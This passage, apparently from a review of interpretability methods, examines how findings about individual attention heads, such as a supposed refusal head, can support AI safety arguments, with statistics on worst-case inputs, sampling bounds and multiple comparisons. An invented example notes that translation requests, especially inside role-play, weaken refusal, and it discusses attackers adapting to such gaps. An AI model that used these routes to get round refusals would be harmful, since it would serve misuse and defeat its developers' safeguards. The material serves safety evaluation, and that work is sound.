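By these standards, the persuasion heads have the best support, because moving their outputs between prompts changes answers in the expected direction. Sycophancy can be decoded from the sycophancy heads, and steering them succeeded, but steering adds a new signal and doesn't show what the heads' own activations do. For refusal, Zhou and colleagues showed that altering a head's attention can change behaviour, but Son and colleagues measured only internal activations in their head experiments.

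### Testing a circuit on its worst inputs

Anyone making a safety argument also needs to know how an explanation fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. The three were the IOI circuit, a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes dates with a later year, and a circuit in a small attention-only model that predicts the next parameter in a description of Python code.

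For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 altered prompts, ran the circuit on all million pairs, and computed the KL divergence between its output and the model's:

| Circuit | Mean | Median | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 5.12 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 3.66 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 2.07 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI pair was 5.6 standard deviations above the mean. But the IOI circuit's average divergence of 5.15 nats is already poor. It means that, in a geometric average, the circuit gives the tokens the model favours about 1/170 of the probability the model gives them. This is compatible with the 87% faithfulness reported by Wang and colleagues, which compares the logits of only two names, while KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also made the test harder by letting the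 altered prompts differ in place and object, not just names.

Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. An average over all objects would dilute this effect. In the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one altered prompt, with a parameter called "file", so the replacement activations were at least partly responsible. The later-year circuit did worst when the original prompt allowed only a few high numbers and the altered prompt allowed almost any. Even then, the circuit's top answer matched the model's in all ten cases.

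Despite the paper's title, the researchers found these cases by random sampling, not by designing prompts to break the circuit. The IOI prompts used only eight objects, so other objects could easily produce worse failures.

Later studies have examined circuits on single prompts, but this kind of test is still useful. Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute the most extreme single-prompt faithfulness scores mainly to division by a small number. That can't explain the IOI circuit's worst cases here, because the KL divergence isn't divided by the model's score.

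## Safeguards for using a head-level finding in a safety argument

Developers can use a safety case, a structured argument that links claims to evidence, to explain why they think a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanistic analysis as one kind of evidence, alongside behavioural tests, benchmarks and records from real-world use. A finding about an attention head would count as mechanistic analysis. But showing that a head raises refusal by an average of $m$ on a set of prompts does not establish that the mechanism will operate whenever someone makes a harmful request.

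### What the inference assumes

That step needs four premises, and a positive average guarantees none of them:

- *Same sign.* The head pushes towards refusal on each tested prompt, not just on balance.
- *Same mechanism.* It does so through the same steps each time, so what researchers learned from one prompt applies to the next.
- *Coverage.* The tested prompts represent every kind of request the model will receive, including requests from people trying to break it.
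- *Stability.* The rest of the model stays as it was during the test.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept that if changing an activation changes how often a model refuses, the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result extends to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals). They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. They blame loose vocabulary, such as "encodes" or "the circuit", more than unreliable findings.

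Joshi and colleagues regard claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt as the hardest to support. For attention heads, rerunning the model on the same prompt removes part of that difficulty, but it doesn't show what a head does on untested prompts.

A head-level finding may not hold after the model is edited or retrained. In GPT-2 small, the average effect of head 10.7 changes sign when the name movers are missing, so a later edit to other heads could reverse a finding even if the head itself is unchanged. Retraining is a bigger problem because nothing in a standard transformer ties a job to a particular head number. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine random seeds for each of four small Pythia models. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared at about the same point in training across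 seeds, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the model varied much more. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to find the head again.

### Seven checks

The checks below start with those that need little beyond the original experiment. Some come from published studies, and the others follow from the arithmetic of averages.

| Check | Premise it tests | Where it comes from |
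|---|---|---|
| Publish the effect for every prompt and position | Same sign | Statistics; Haklay and colleagues for positions |
| Report the signed mean and the mean absolute effect | Same sign | Kramár and colleagues |
| Split the prompts into groups fixed in advance | Same sign, coverage | Statistics |
| Look for unplanned groups, then test them on new prompts against random splits | Same mechanism | Rai and colleagues for random splits; statistics for the new prompts |
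| Run transfer tests between groups | Same mechanism | Rai and colleagues; *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* |
| Search for the worst inputs | Coverage | uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso |
| State the scope, and measure again after any change to the model | Coverage, stability | Joshi and colleagues for scope; Vaidvanathan and colleagues' interactions for the repeat |

The third check requires the developer to write down the groups before seeing any effects. Otherwise it becomes the fourth check without the safeguard of new prompts.

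The scope of a head-level finding depends on the interventions used to test it as well as the prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines every score as an average over a declared set of inputs and a declared set of interventions. One of its experiments tested a simplified version of a small image classifier by replacing the values of internal units with their values from another image. The simplified model agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%, so a claim about how well the two models agree needs to state the replacement rate.

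### An invented refusal head

The following case is invented. A developer tests one head on 1,000 harmful requests by replacing its output with the one from a harmless request. The measure is the refusal lead, the logit of a refusing first word minus the logit of a compliant one. The head raises the lead by 1.0 on 940 prompts and lowers it by 2.0 on the other 60. The mean effect is

$$\frac{940 \times 1.0 - 60 \times 2.0}{1000} = 0.82,$$

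with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.86. A report that stopped there would describe a head that reliably supports refusal.

Publishing the per-prompt effects reveals the 60 reversals, and publishing per-position effects could reveal more. On the 940 prompts, for example, the head might add 3.0 at one position and subtract 2.0 at another, for a net effect of about 1.0 if the two effects are roughly additive.

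The mean absolute effect is $(940 \times 1.0 + 60 \times 2.0)/1000 = 1.06$, and the cancellation ratio is $1 - 0.82/1.06 = 0.23$. From the two means alone, a reader can calculate the harm averaged over all prompts, which is half the difference between the means, or 0.12. That could come from 6% of prompts at −2.0 or from 12% at −1.0, so the two means don't replace the full list of individual values.

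Limiting the scores to a fixed range would hide the problem. Asiaee's patching score runs from 0 to 1, and a patch that makes the answer worse scores 0. If the developer limited the invented effects the same way, the mean would rise to 0.94.

The developer had planned to compare four topics, with 250 requests each. If 15 of the reversals fall in each topic, every topic has a mean of 0.82, and the comparison shows no difference. Planned groups help only if somebody correctly guessed which property separates the reversals from the other requests.

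Reading the 60 prompts suggests a better one, because they all ask the model to translate a harmful text. To check that this isn't a coincidence, the developer writes 100 new requests, each in a plain version and a translation version, and predicts an effect of +1.0 for the plain versions and −2.0 for the translation versions. If the predictions hold, the two versions differ by 3.0 on average, whereas random halves of the same 200 prompts would typically differ by about 0.2. The developer has to choose the group by the wording of the prompts, because the 60 lowest scores would have a low average even if the scores were pure noise.

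The developer can then test whether a circuit found on plain requests also works on translations, and the reverse. If both circuits work on both groups, the developer has little evidence of a second mechanism, even though the head's effect reversed, because a single rule could produce the reversal. For example, the head might raise refusal when a text reads as a request and lower it when the text reads as a quotation. The test also needs to be sensitive enough to find a difference, which is why *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* included a positive control and reported the smallest advantage it could reliably detect. Whatever the result, the developer can no longer say that the head supports refusal on translations.

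Searching for worse inputs might turn up a translation request inside a role-play, on which the head lowers the refusal lead by 3.5. Whether this matters depends on the rest of the model. If the lead would be 5.0 without the head, it falls to 1.5 and the model still refuses. If it would be 3.0, it falls to −0.5 and the model complies.

After these checks, the developer could defend the claim that, in this version of the model, the head raises the refusal lead by about 1.0 on plain English requests about four topics and lowers it by about 2.0 on requests to translate. This is much narrower than "this head supports refusal", but it prevents a serious mistake, such as doubling the head's output as a safety measure. If later layers responded roughly linearly, doubling the output would raise the average refusal lead by another 0.82 but lower the lead on translations by another 2.0.

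The average also depends on who is using the model, because attackers who discover that translation works will send almost only translations. If translations make up a share $p$ of harmful requests, the mean effect is $1 - 3p$, which reaches zero when a third of the requests are translations.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the developer limits the claim to plain requests, tests 1,000 new ones, and finds no reversals. If the true share of reversals is $u$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

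$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 1,000 prompts the bound is 0.3%, which would allow up to 3,000 reversals in a million requests. For a group with only 20 prompts, the bound is 14%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 prompts from that group, however many the developer has tested from other groups.

The prompts also have to be independent, and many datasets contain far fewer independent prompts than they appear to. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a million pairs that reuse the same prompts, so they treat them as 1,000 independent samples when they calculate how reliable their percentiles are. A thousand requests generated from 15 templates have a similar problem.

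The same paper gives sample sizes for when the developer cares about the size of the worst effects rather than a yes-or-no failure. With 1,049 independent samples, the 99.5th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95% probability. A similar guarantee for the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% probability, takes 31,236 samples. Neither guarantee limits how large the effects can be on inputs beyond that percentile.

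In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviors too rare for ordinary evaluations to catch. Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each query, they measure the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted output, which may be above zero even if the model refuses every time in a small test. They then extrapolate from the ten worst queries, assuming that $-\ln p$ for the worst query in $n$ falls as a power of $n$.

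For example, suppose $-\ln p$ is 10 for the worst query in 100 and 8 for the worst in 1,000. If it keeps falling by a fifth with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it should be about 5.1 for the worst in 100,000. The probability of the unwanted output would then have risen from 0.005% to 0.6%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their misuse tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. The method forecasts outputs directly, without any claim about heads, so it would be a useful independent check on a safety argument that relies on such a claim.

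But these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse tests cover only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. The 0.3% bound has the same limitation. Attackers don't choose requests at random, and they can reuse a successful request indefinitely. More random samples from the original distribution won't fix this, so the developer needs to search for failures deliberately.

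A deliberate search makes the average unrepresentative, but weighting can correct this. In the invented case, the developer could draw half the tests from the usual mix and half from translations alone. Translations would then make up 53% of the tests instead of 6%, so each gets a weight of 0.06/0.53, or 0.11, and each plain request gets a weight of 2. The weighted mean is still 0.82, but the developer has seen about nine times as many translations. Asiaee uses this kind of weighting when choosing interventions, and reports that it works better for finding failures than for confirming high scores. In one case, weighting raised the number of tests needed to confirm that a simplified model was at least 90% faithful from 64 to 131.

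Developers may also check results as they arrive and stop once they seem good enough, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too optimistic. Asiaee's intervals remain valid however often someone checks. On the IOI task, confirming that a 13-head circuit had an average recovery of at least 90% took 102 samples, compared with 1,875 using a simpler method with the same guarantee. Developers can therefore estimate an average carefully with few samples, but an average recovery of 90% is still compatible with complete failure on a tenth of prompts.

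### Many heads, many groups and many analysts

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Some of its activations on 300 film-review sentences correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, although the network had learned nothing.

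A developer who scans 1,024 heads runs the same risk. Suppose none of the heads has any average effect, their effects vary independently across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.71 (as in the invented case), and the developer tests 1,000 prompts. The largest of the 1,024 averages would be about 0.07 by chance, so chance would not explain an average of 0.82. But if the developer also looks at 20 groups of 20 prompts, the largest of the 20,480 group averages would be about 0.6 by chance, so a developer who searches for a group in which some head seems to matter will find one.

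The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Methods that control the false discovery rate are less strict because they limit only the expected share of false findings among those reported. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists testing frameworks for screening thousands of components as one contribution statisticians could still make.

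In a safety argument, the correction for multiple comparisons should be strict for reassuring claims and more lenient for warnings. If the developer claims that the head is safe in all 20 groups, the upper bounds on the failure rate must all hold at once. With 20 prompts per group and no failures, the Bonferroni correction raises each group's upper bound from 14% to 26%. A sign that the head does harm in one group deserves a follow-up test even if it wouldn't be statistically significant after correction.

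Correcting for the number of tests doesn't show that a group of heads does anything useful. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped prompts by which parts of the OLMoE model they activated, and found 22 heads that tended to focus their attention on the same prompts within one group. The structure in that group of prompts was clearer than in any of ten random divisions of the prompts. Yet removing the heads improved the model's predictions, and did so more on prompts outside the group than inside it.

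Xu's comparison with random sets of heads is a good idea, but it uses only five sets per test. Some reported differences exceed 50 standard deviations, and the standard deviation is estimated from five numbers. Ranking the chosen heads against five random sets can't give a p-value lower than 1/6. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random controls are enough to get below 0.05.

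Analysts can also reach different conclusions from the same model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked how often defensible analyses agree on a statement for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Two combinations chosen at random led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers.

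Much of this disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, against 42% for random circuits. Pooling the sizes reversed the comparison, much as in the Berkeley admissions data, and made the circuits look less consistent than random ones (73% disagreement against 68%).

The 73% probably overstates the problem for circuits that work. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from 51% for circuits that barely did the task to 95% for the best sizes. The study also covers only one model and one task. But Mahale's remedy would suit claims about heads too. The analyst lists the defensible settings in advance, runs them all, and reports how many support the claim. For the refusal head, the settings could include noising and denoising, several kinds of replacement prompt, and two measures of refusal.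 If the sign of the average effect depends on the settings, the developer should report that.

### Costs, subdivision and the case for averages

For one head the developer has already chosen, the main experiment takes about 3,000 runs, because each of 1,000 prompts needs an original, an altered and a patched run. The second and third checks and the per-prompt part of the first reuse those runs. Measuring the effect at each position takes one more patched run per prompt for every position tested. Scanning all 1,024 heads by exact patching takes over a million runs. Transfer tests take more compute per head because every group needs a new circuit search, and measuring the noise takes several searches per group. Searching for the worst inputs has no natural end, so the developer should report how long the search lasted and what methods it used.

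A more serious objection is that the developer can always find another way to divide the prompts. If they divide them enough, every prompt becomes its own group, and they have a list of results instead of an explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds to this worry because the circuits it found for common and rare words looked different but did the same job.

A developer could reasonably stop splitting the prompts into groups once further splits no longer improve predictions on new prompts. In the invented case, predicting an effect of 0.82 for every prompt gives a mean squared error of 0.51. Making separate predictions for plain requests and translations reduces the error to zero, so splitting by topic as well can't reduce it further. Predictions for a real head would still have some error, and the developer would have to compare the improvement from each split with the improvement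 from random splits.

The developer must also be able to assign a new prompt to one of the groups, and Rai and colleagues leave open how to do this for their clusters. Until the developer can, a finding that the head works on prompts in cluster 3 can't help a monitor decide whether to trust the head on a new request.

These safeguards are unnecessary for a claim about average behaviour, such as a forecast of how an edit will change the overall quality of a chatbot's answers, because gains on some prompts can make up for losses on others. But in a safety argument, a few harmful answers can matter more than thousands of correct refusals, so gains on other prompts may not make up for them.

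A related objection comes from the pragmatic view, Joshi and colleagues' term for judging interpretability by whether it helps with well-chosen test tasks. On this view, if an intervention on a head improves safety in tests, a developer may not need to know how it works. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider claims only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail in deployment. In the invented case, doubling the head's output would pass any test that averaged over the original 1,000 prompts.

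Developers can also argue that the safety case doesn't rest on any single finding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many, and says it isn't clear that current approaches are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. Using several safeguards is sensible, but their combined strength depends on whether they fail on the same prompts. If two safeguards each miss 6% of harmful requests independently, together they miss 0.36%. If they both miss the same requests, such as translated ones, together they still miss 6%. Each safeguard's average failure rate is 6% in both cases, so the developer needs results for individual prompts to tell the cases apart.
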